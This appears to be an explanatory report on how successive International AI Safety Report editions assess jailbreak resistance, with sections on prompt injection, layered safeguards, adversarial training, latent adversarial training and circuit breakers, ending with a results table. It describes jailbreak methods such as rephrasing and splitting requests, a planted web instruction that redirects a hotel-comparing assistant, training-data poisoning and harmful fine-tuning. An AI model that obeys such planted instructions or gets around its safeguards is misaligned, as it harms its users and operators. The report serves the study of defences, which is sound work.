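# Jailbreak Resistance and Adversarial Robustness in the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

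## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that also writes code. Governments asked for the Report in 2023, and independent researchers write it. It covers, among other topics, whether a determined person can still get a leading AI system to give harmful help, such as with a crime or a weapon, and whether this has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the February edition that attacks have become more difficult but still sometimes work.

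Jailbreak resistance became more important in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models with extra protections because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help people create biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe these releases in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, one of two short reports published between the full editions. A company that releases such a model is relying on its safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. If people can easily get past the safeguards, they offer little protection.

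### How a model learns to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge before developers train it to refuse requests. Developers first collect and clean a very large number of examples from across the internet, then run pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power. Over weeks or months, training software running on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This produces a base model with broad knowledge of subjects including chemistry, computer security and cooking.

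Models learn to refuse requests in the next stage, post-training. The most common technique in this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answers a range of requests, human evaluators rate the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If evaluators consistently rate a refusal above working instructions for a burglary, the model tends to refuse similar requests after enough ratings. Developers may also fine-tune the model on written demonstrations of good answers, and most use adversarial training, in which they create attacks on the model and train it to handle them properly. Any training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training.

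The Second Key Update describes the human ratings used in training as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Some requests also have no single right answer. The 2026 Report gives the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats, which a student, a civil servant or someone planning an attack might ask in the same words. Training also covers a finite set of requests, and the 2026 Report notes that even with a perfect training signal, a model can fail to apply what it learned to new situations. Someone who wants to defeat safety training therefore looks for a request that differs in form from the training examples but asks for the same thing.

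Such a search can succeed because the model usually retains the ability to help. Safety training changes how the model tends to respond, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. The Second Key Update describes developers training models to resist misuse "even when they possess potentially dangerous knowledge".

The best evidence that the knowledge stays in the model comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. People who have the weights can undo a model's safety training with some further training. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", a family of methods meant to suppress particular knowledge inside a model. The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that other researchers have reversed unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. So few examples probably couldn't teach a model a dangerous subject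 from scratch, so it is more likely that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Developers could filter the pre-training data to keep a model from learning dangerous information. This shows promise for broad fields such as weapons development but seems to work less well for simpler behaviour such as producing offensive text. However, the datasets are too large for developers to be sure they have removed everything, and the information often has legitimate uses. A model trained on many virology papers may be more helpful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants to cause harm. Customers pay for strong coding skills, which hackers can also use. Developers mostly keep abilities like these and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

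### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In the executive summary of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues name two kinds, rephrasing a request and breaking it into smaller steps. Split requests are hard to defend against because each step may look harmless by itself.

If a school's homework assistant refuses to write essays for pupils, and a pupil rewords her request until it writes one, she has jailbroken it. She is both the user and the attacker, and she gets the essay she wanted against the wishes of the school that set the rule.

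If she had found a wording that produced an essay on nearly any subject, she would have had a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. The difference matters when the stakes are higher, because a long and dangerous project requires many answers, and a trick that yields only one may not get someone far. A universal jailbreak works repeatedly, and its finder can share it with others.

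In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or of the company operating it. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to compare hotels, and the assistant might rank one first because its owner hid text on his web page instructing AI systems to do so. The traveller broke no rule and may never learn what happened. The danger is greater with AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little human oversight. Agents can already send emails and make purchases, so a planted instruction might do the user more harm than a bad hotel recommendation would.

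The two attacks also call for different responses. A company can close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its system, but closing the traveller's account would not stop the hotel owner, who has no account.

The Report uses "prompt injection" more loosely than this. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe it as "giving an AI model specific inputs designed to circumvent safeguards", which fits both the pupil and the hotel owner. The 2026 Report's glossary defines jailbreaking but not prompt injection. Both documents chart the share of "prompt injection" attacks that succeed, but readers cannot tell from the label alone which kind of attacker the figures concern.

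Much of what is known about either attack comes from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Criminals do not usually publish their methods or failures.

### Where a defence can sit

The model is only one part of what a customer uses. In the 2026 Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. "Frontier system" here means one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including the filters and monitors around the model. An attack may have to get past all of these.

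Safety training changes the model's own weights, while filters check the text going in and out. An input filter screens each request before the model answers. It is often a classifier that flags harmful material, either a separate model or a small detector attached to the main one. An output filter screens the answer in the same way. It can catch attacks that an input filter misses, because a thoroughly disguised question can still produce recognisable instructions for something dangerous, though users can try to disguise the answer as well. Filters need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, an error known as a false refusal.

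In account monitoring, a company looks for signs of malicious use across a customer's conversations over time and can end service to that customer. In principle, this can catch someone who splits a harmful task across several conversations, none of which would trigger a filter. However, the 2026 Report notes that some misuse remains difficult to detect, and that strict enforcement can shut out researchers who probe systems to make them safer. Companies can also monitor a model's internal computations, or the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

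The Report calls using several of these safeguards together defence-in-depth. The Second Key Update illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose, for illustration, that safety training, an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But an adaptive attacker, who studies a particular defence and changes method to suit it, will look for an input that defeats every layer at once. To the extent that the attacker succeeds, an input that gets past one layer will probably get past the others too, and the combined chance rises towards one in ten. The Second Key Update cites research showing that several layers together can still fall to attacks designed to break each of them.

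Most of these defences require the company to run the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without filters or an account that anyone could monitor. Only the safety training is built into the weights, and a skilled person can remove it.

### Who writes the Report, and how

The Report began at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK government also provides the secretariat, housed in its AI Security Institute, until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

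Governments commissioned the Report, but the chair and an independent writing team, of more than 30 people for the 2026 edition, have full discretion over its content. Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members give only technical feedback. The writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safeguards the Report assesses, were among the company reviewers in 2026. The Report makes no policy recommendations.

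Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to its summary (Bengio, 2026). The panel listed in the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had members from 30 countries. The difference is the United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the first panel but has no member on the 2026 list.

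The series ran to five publications between May 2024 and February 2026:

- The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, and its authors presented it at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page describes its scope as a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Seventy-five experts contributed.
- The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. By then the number of experts had grown to 100.
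- The First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, dates from 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025).
- The Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, dates from 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
- The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, as PR Newswire (2026) announced, in the same month as the AI Impact Summit in India.

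The Key Updates exist because a yearly report proved too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer, explains that models trained to reason step by step were a recent development when the first full report appeared, and that by October millions of people were using them every day.

The Report reviews other people's research, and its writers run no attacks of their own, so its findings on jailbreaks are only as reliable as the published studies it cites. The reference lists of the Second Key Update and the 2026 Report mark with an asterisk any work that comes from an AI company or mainly from authors employed by one. Both documents credit their chart of attack success rates to a single 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, as cited in an Anthropic document, and both the study and the Anthropic document carry the asterisk. The 2026 edition draws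 on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover systems released in 2026.

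## What each edition said about circumventing safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the Report's finding on jailbreaks changed from attackers succeeding "with low to moderate effort" to attacks that "have become more difficult". Safeguards probably improved over that time, but the two phrases are hard to compare because the Report's writers first described effort, then success rates, and then used "difficult", which could refer to either. Ten weeks before they called attacks more difficult, they had written that getting past safeguards might be growing cheaper relative to the cost of defence.

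### How much effort attackers needed, 2024 and January 2025

The interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, contains the earliest version of the finding that attackers can get past safeguards "with low to moderate effort". The highlights of the executive summary leave this out. They say that technical methods for reducing risk "all have limitations", but their example is the poor state of techniques for explaining why a model produces a given output. They also describe research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science".

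By then, researchers had published a good deal about breaking safety-trained models. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, examined how safety training fails. In April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (LLMs are large language models). Calling these attacks "simple" is close to saying that they take low to moderate effort.

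However, "moderate effort" could mean an afternoon or a month of work, by an amateur or a security professional. Without knowing which, nobody can say how much harder attacks have become since.

In the first full edition, published in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the advantage "generally remains with attackers", who need "only moderate effort". This version omits the word "low", but its wording does not suggest an improvement. "Remains" implies that little had changed, and "only" implies that the writers did not consider moderate effort much of an obstacle.

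This version also compares attackers and defenders, which the earlier phrase did not. The effort an attack takes does not determine who is ahead, because attackers could need a great deal of effort and still have the advantage if defenders needed even more.

The writers finished this edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. The note does not mention jailbreaks, though a successful jailbreak of a more capable model could do more harm.

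### November 2025: from effort to success rates

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the success rate of prompt injection attacks had been "falling slightly over time", but that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. This was the first time the series supported the finding with numbers, though they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how much effort they took.

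In the full passage, Bengio and colleagues qualify the decline in success rates with "slightly", but they leave that word out of the highlights at the front and the caption under the chart. The caption adds that the rate "remains relatively high". Someone who read only the highlights would get a somewhat better impression of the trend than someone who read the full passage.

The highlights also attribute the successes to "sophisticated attackers" without defining the phrase. If it takes great skill to succeed half the time, most would-be criminals presumably do worse. But a main piece of evidence in the passage is a public competition, run by Zou and colleagues, that collected over 60,000 successful attacks. Some entrants were no doubt very skilled, but a public competition is an odd basis for a claim about sophisticated attackers in particular.

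The report cites ten papers on improving adversarial training, five on doing it more effectively or at larger scale and five on algorithms that make models more robust. But it also cites four studies as evidence that attackers still "routinely devise new attacks" that work on new models. Two of those four studies date from 2024, so they cannot show how well the models of late 2025 resisted attacks.

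In the next paragraph, the report says "some evidence suggests" that the cost of getting past safeguards is falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. This directly follows the statement that attacks succeed slightly less often, and the report does not explain how the two claims fit together.

In their conclusion, they explain that any statement about a trend is uncertain because researchers have few shared metrics for judging how well safeguards perform over time, and because people disagree about whether current approaches are sufficient.

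### February 2026: attacks "have become more difficult"

The second full edition has the most optimistic sentence of the series on this subject. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that attacks designed to elicit harmful outputs "have become more difficult", but they add in the same sentence that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it up.

The chapter on safeguards is more cautious. It repeats the warning about rephrasing almost word for word but leaves out the part about attacks becoming more difficult. Instead, it says that the success rate of attacks "has been falling, but remains relatively high", and later that developers have made progress on robustness but attackers "still succeed at a high rate". "More difficult" is therefore probably a plain-language version of the falling success rate, written for readers who won't reach the chart.

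One other passage, the caption to the chapter's table of four kinds of jailbreak, comes close to the summary's claim. In it, Bengio and colleagues say that many leading models "now resist most of these methods", although people keep finding new ones. They cite no source for this. The studies they cite for the four methods date from 2023 and 2024, so by late 2025 developers had had about a year or more to train their models against these methods. Resistance to well-known methods is an improvement, since many people who try to jailbreak a model probably copy a published method, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who can invent their own.

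Bengio and colleagues use similar wording for biological and chemical weapons, where a jailbreak could do the most harm. They write that safeguards "have improved over time but remain imperfect", citing two studies in which researchers got past filters. They add that many safeguards in this area have not been thoroughly tested.

The most pessimistic statement, in a passage on gaps in the evidence, is that progress on worst-case robustness "has been slow". Worst-case robustness is how well a system holds up against the best attack anyone can find. This statement and the executive summary can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose the best red team needed one hour to break a company's model in 2024 and ten hours to break its successor in 2025. The successor took ten times as long to break, but a test that records only whether anyone got through would show no progress.

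However, the statement about slow progress has weak support. The three works cited at the end of the sentence are all about open-weight models, the subject of its second half. None is about the worst-case robustness of the closed systems that most people use.

Elsewhere, the chapter does support a related point, that attackers are "consistently able" to develop new attacks that work on leading models. Its discussion of technical challenges also says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Engineers in many other safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet show that a language model meets such a standard for refusing harmful requests.

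### Comparing the four versions

| Edition | Claim about effort | Claim about trend | Main evidence | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Attackers succeed "with low to moderate effort" | None in the finding itself | Published research on attacks | Technical methods "all have limitations"; the science is not settled |
| First full report, January 2025 | Attackers need "only moderate effort" | The advantage "generally remains with attackers" | Published research on attacks | Writing ended on 5 December 2024, before the o3 results |
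| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No direct measure; about half of attacks succeed within ten tries | Success rates falling "slightly"; circumvention perhaps getting cheaper relative to defence | Success rates that developers reported; a competition with over 60,000 successful attacks | Few shared metrics for judging safeguards over time |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Attacks "have become more difficult" | Success rates falling but "relatively high"; worst-case progress "has been slow" | The same sources for success rates and the competition | Limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses |

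The first two rows of the table describe effort, while the third describes success rates. A falling success rate suggests that attackers need more tries, but ten tries might take a minute or a week, so the table doesn't show how much longer an attack took in February 2026 than in May 2024.

The later editions also no longer say which side is ahead. The January 2025 report said that attackers had the advantage. In November, Bengio and colleagues called the contest between attack and defence "dynamic", and in February 2026 they described it as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers fix weaknesses as people discover them and attackers look for more. Neither description implies that defenders have pulled ahead. The writers may have become less sure that attackers were ahead, but they do not say so.

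The last two rows differ in tone more than in evidence. Less than a week separated the Second Key Update from the February edition's cut-off for evidence, so few new studies could have appeared. Both charts draw on Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing how the company built and tested the model. The February edition cites the same four studies as the November update, plus a fifth from 2024, to show that attackers keep finding new methods.

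The two documents also had largely the same writers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers of both, and all eleven members of the November writing group also worked on the February edition. There is little reason to think the team favoured developers. Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the February edition, co-wrote the 2024 paper on simple attacks, and Stephen Casper, another writer, co-wrote a study of how to defeat layered safeguards.

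The changes were mostly in emphasis. The description of the trend dropped "slightly", and "about half the time" became "a high rate", so readers have to find the number on the chart. The claim also became broader, because the executive summary refers to attacks designed to elicit harmful outputs in general, while the chart shows what both documents call prompt injection.

### What "more difficult" refers to

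The most direct evidence that attacks have become more difficult would be the number of hours a skilled red team needs to find a working jailbreak. In their discussions of safeguards in both November and February, Bengio and colleagues report success rates and numbers of attacks but not hours, although the UK AI Security Institute has timed how long its own experts need.

The November reference list includes a study of filters, Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), whose full title mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". The report's writers cite it to show that such filters can detect and prevent harmful outputs, but they don't mention how long the attackers spent.

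Success rates are an imperfect substitute, partly because they depend on the attackers and the test conditions. In the section on risk management practices, Bengio and colleagues say that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can significantly affect the results. They also cite researchers who question whether red-teaming produces reliable and reproducible results. If two companies use different teams to test their models, the model with the lower attack success rate is not necessarily harder to break.

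The executive summary also names no systems, so it is unclear which ones it refers to. The chart covers major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, while the caption about resisting known methods refers to "many" leading models without naming any. The edition does name some models that companies released with extra safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. These would be plausible examples of systems that have become harder to attack, but the edition does not connect them with the claim.

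Bengio and colleagues say that companies increasingly deploy systems that combine a safety-trained model with filters and other monitors, and that developers vary widely in the safeguards they apply. Attacks may have become much harder on a few heavily defended systems and barely harder on the rest. "Attacks have become more difficult" would then be a fair summary overall, but it would mislead someone whose company was using one of the less protected models.

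### Relative cost and absolute difficulty

The November statement about cost and the February statement about difficulty can both be true, although the first suggests that attackers are gaining and the second that they are losing ground. The first concerns the ratio of the cost of attack to the cost of defence, while the second concerns the attack alone. The ratio falls whenever the cost of defence grows faster than the cost of attack, even if both are rising.

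Suppose that breaking a system takes 5 hours of work in one year and 50 hours the next, while defending it takes 1,000 hours in the first year and 40,000 in the second. Attacks have become ten times harder, but the attacker's work has fallen from 0.5% of the defender's to 0.125%.

For an attacker, the total time a jailbreak takes matters more than the ratio of the company's work to the attacker's. A person with a few free evenings and no special training will give up if a jailbreak takes 50 hours, however much work the company did to make it take that long. For the company, the ratio matters more over time. If adding an hour of work for attackers takes the company hundreds of hours, it may eventually decide that it cannot sustain the effort, or it may cut back on protection for its cheaper products.

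The two statements may be about different kinds of attack. To support the claim about falling relative costs, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, whatever the model's size. They also cite research which found that fine-tuning a model for one harmful purpose can make it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on other subjects.

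In both cases, the attacker changes the model itself. Someone using a jailbreak can only type requests into a finished product and hope that one gets past its training and filters. The February executive summary is describing jailbreaking when it refers to users rephrasing their requests. Tampering with models could therefore become easier while jailbreaking them becomes harder.

The evidence that relative costs are falling is thin. The fine-tuning studies show how far the damage can spread, but they don't measure cost. The study of training data suggests that one kind of attack needs few resources, but the writers give no figures for the cost of defending against it. Showing that the relative cost is decreasing would also require comparable figures from at least two points in time. The writers are suitably cautious in saying that "some evidence suggests" a decrease.

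By contrast, the statement that attacks have become more difficult has no such qualification. It has somewhat better support, since the success rates cover a series of models over more than a year. A reader who saw only the two sentences might take February's as settled and November's as a passing suggestion, but neither is based on a direct measurement of the effort attackers need.

The writers do not reconcile the two statements. The February chapter on safeguards covers much of the same material as the November passage, including adversarial training and the competition with over 60,000 successful attacks, but omits the sentence about relative cost without explanation. The writers may have come to doubt that claim, or they may have found no place for it in a chapter organised by type of safeguard.

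### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a related statement of AI safety research priorities by scientists from several countries, first published in 2025. Its 2026 version makes the stronger claim that developers' work has greatly increased the effort attackers need.

The Singapore statement goes further than the February edition in two ways. "Greatly" implies a large change, while "more difficult" could describe a small one. The statement also credits developers directly, whereas the sentence in the executive summary gives no reason why attacks have become harder. Because it again describes the effort attackers need, the statement is also easier to compare with the findings of May 2024 and January 2025. If attackers needed only moderate effort then and need far more now, safeguards have improved substantially, though the statement again gives no unit for measuring the change.

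The Consensus is not an independent check on the Report. Bengio is the first-named author of the 2025 version, and its other authors include Casper and Sören Mindermann, who have both worked on the Report since its interim edition. The Consensus is meant to set out what researchers should work on next, and any claim it makes about progress is only as strong as the measurements behind it. For a claim about effort, those measurements would have to include how long skilled attackers took to break earlier systems and how long they take now.

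## The case that attackers keep the advantage over safety training

Many researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems behave under deliberate attack, expect attacks to keep working, even if they get harder every year, for as long as developers rely on training alone. They think training protects a model against the attacks its developers have found and similar ones, but attackers can still look for different kinds. The interim report of 2024 and the first full report of January 2025 took largely the same position.

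Some of the people who hold this view work at the companies that build the models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker it could face, someone who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. This standard is demanding but usual in computer security, where engineers assume that an attacker will eventually learn how a system works.

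### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is the basic defence against jailbreaks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, describes it as a loop. A red team or a program first searches for inputs that make the model give a harmful answer. The developers label each input with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal. They retrain the model on these examples, along with ordinary requests so that it does not learn to refuse everything. The search then starts again, because the retrained model may have different weaknesses.

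A formula describes what the loop is trying to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L\big(f_{\theta}(a(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $y$ is the right response to it. An attack $a$ changes the request to $a(x)$, and $A$ is the set of attacks the developers consider. The model $f$ has weights $\theta$, so $f_{\theta}(a(x))$ is its answer to the altered request. The loss $L$ grows as the answer gets further from the right response.

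Read from the inside out, the formula means that for each request, the developers find the attack in $A$ that produces the worst answer. They then average these worst losses over all requests ($\mathbb{E}$) and choose the weights that minimize the average.

The result depends on which tricks are in $A$. Suppose the developers of the school's homework assistant include three: claiming to be a teacher, asking in French, and asking for a "sample" essay. The loss is 1 if the assistant writes the essay and 0 if it declines. Before training, the first and third tricks work, so the worst loss is 1. After training, none of them works, so the worst loss is 0. But a pupil who asks for a speech on the same subject may still get her essay, because the developers didn't include that trick in $A$.

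A second gap is that the formula requires the worst attack in $A$, but developers can only use the worst one their search finds. If the search is weak, the model can score well in training and still be vulnerable to kinds of attacks the developers had thought of.

Research on image recognition suggests that robustness depends heavily on how well developers search for attacks to train against. Nasr and colleagues say that training on a fixed collection of old attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt. Only training that includes a continuing search for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack covered by the search.

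### Why developers cannot search every input

Putting every possible input in $A$ would remedy this, but it would require a thorough search that the UK government's interim report calls intractable, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a request is 20 words long. There are then 50,000²⁰ possible requests, or about 10⁹⁴. A computer checking a billion requests a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶ of them by now. Each extra word multiplies the total by another 50,000, and people often give current models documents thousands of words long.

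Nearly all of these requests would be gibberish, but developers cannot ignore the strange ones, because models can interpret some inputs that no ordinary user would write. A few of the most effective attacks have looked very unnatural.

Text is also harder to search for attacks than images are. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly, check whether the change brings the image classifier closer to a mistake, and continue in the same direction. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. This hinders attackers who use programs, but it also makes it harder for developers to tell how robust their models are. Shah and colleagues, citing Nicholas Carlini, note that it is unclear how anyone would check that a language model had become robust. A search that finds no attack doesn't show that the model is secure, because the search may have been poor.

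A mathematical proof could in theory cover every input without testing each one, but the interim report says this is not possible with current models and methods. Developers therefore have to generalise from the attacks they have tried, while an attacker can succeed with a single input the developers missed.

### The record of image classifiers

Researchers met this problem in image recognition long before chatbots existed. They could change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make the program label it as something else. Shah and colleagues say the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers. Anyone with access to an image classifier's weights can still fool it easily.

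Many of those papers proposed defences that seemed to work at first. According to Nasr and colleagues, other researchers regularly broke defences from leading conferences with variants of known, simple attacks. The original tests had used attackers who were too weak or did not try to adapt.

Defending image classifiers was in one respect easier than defending against jailbreaks. Researchers usually allowed the attacker only small changes to the pixels, so they knew what $A$ contained. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a person can completely rewrite a request and still be asking for the same thing. Since researchers could not solve the more clearly defined image problem in ten years, there is little reason to expect a quick solution for jailbreaks.

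The comparison has weaknesses, though. Customers of a closed model cannot see its weights, so they lack the access that makes image classifiers so easy to fool. A single error is also enough to mislabel a picture, whereas a harmful answer may run to several pages, and a defence could interrupt it at any point. The history of image classifiers is good evidence that training does not produce general robustness, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to jailbreak a particular closed system.

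### Why safety training fails on unfamiliar requests

The most influential explanation of jailbreaks dates from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some successful jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The model sometimes complies with the harmful request as a result.

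The second reason was mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never saw while learning to refuse. It then answers them as it would ordinary requests.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which were then among the most capable models. Given 32 undisguised harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none. When the researchers tried 28 attack methods on each request, at least one worked for every request on both models. On another 317 requests, their best few methods succeeded for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

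These numbers come from models that are more than three years old. The researchers counted any answer on the right topic as a success without checking whether it was accurate, so some of the answers might have been little use to a criminal. Because they could not inspect the models' training, they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

Two of their observations have held up better. Claude v1.3 refused every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other methods still worked. They also found that some attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not understand the disguised request. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, and developers have to extend safety training to all of them.

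Wei and colleagues therefore argued that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument leaves open the possibility that developers could use a model's growing abilities to improve its refusals.

### The limits and side effects of fixing known attacks

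Even if developers cannot anticipate every attack, they can respond to the ones people discover. The interim report says that generating more attacks to train on is only a partial solution.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a model to resist one attack can give it much less protection against another. The paper compares two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, one with ordinary safety training and one with adversarial training against a particular automated attack. That attack succeeded 88.7% of the time on the first version and 7.8% on the second. A different automated attack succeeded 85.8% of the time on the first and 68.7% on the second.

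Adversarial training also seemed to make the model less useful. The model scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary version. Their training also differed in other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

The interim report goes further and says that adversarial training can sometimes make a language model less robust to attacks that were not part of the training. A developer who fixes one weakness may therefore create another without noticing. Developers need to repeat their old tests after every round of training, and a long list of fixed weaknesses is poor evidence that a model is secure. The report claims only that this happens sometimes and with certain attacks, which does not mean that adversarial training is counterproductive overall.

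The same passage gives a commercial reason for slow progress. In image recognition, models that are more robust to attack often perform worse on ordinary pictures. A company may reject a method that helps in the worst case if it makes the product worse for typical customers, few of whom want to jailbreak it. The interim report adds that more refined methods may improve this trade-off.

### Training on a model's internal states

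Researchers who are more optimistic about training have tried to avoid searching through inputs. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. Very different requests for the same thing can produce similar activations. A defence that works on the activations might therefore cover many inputs, including some that nobody has thought of.

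Latent adversarial training applies this idea to the loop described above. Developers look for small changes to the activations that would make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well in spite of them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model into two parts. The first part, written here as $h$, turns the request into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an answer. In its simplest form, the aim is then:

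$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(h_{\theta}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attack is now $\delta$, a list of numbers added to the activations, and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. In the targeted version, each harmful request comes with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and the method searches for the $\delta$ that pushes the model towards the harmful answer.

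This restores the advantages that image researchers had. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so a program can search them efficiently, and $\varepsilon$ sets a clear limit on the changes. However, some requests may change the activations by more than $\varepsilon$, and the training would not cover them. Developers cannot simply raise the limit either. Shah and colleagues point out that a large enough change could amount to making the model believe that its developers want the bad behaviour, and training it to resist would then teach it the wrong lesson.

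### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something harmful. They argued that attackers can ask for a harmful answer in countless ways, but that there are far fewer kinds of harmful answer, and that the internal states behind an answer do not depend on how the attacker asked for it. If so, developers would need good examples of harmful outputs but would not have to anticipate every attack.

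Their method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful material, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to differ from it on the first set and match it on the second. At each step they minimise:

$$c_s\cdot\max\big(0,\ \cos(r_s,\,r'_s)\big)\;+\;c_r\cdot\lVert r_r-r'_r\rVert$$

Here $r_s$ and $r'_s$ are the internal states of the original and the new model on a harmful text, while $r_r$ and $r'_r$ are their states on an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term falls to zero once the new model's state no longer resembles the one that would have led to a harmful answer. The second term is the distance between the two models' states on ordinary text, and keeping it small keeps the new model useful.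 The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift during training from all the emphasis on the first term to equal emphasis on both.

The table below gives the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over ten tests, one of which involved no attack. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal states.

| Model | Defence | Harmful requests answered | MT-Bench score |
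|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary safety training | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | Cygnet | 0.8% | 8.21 |

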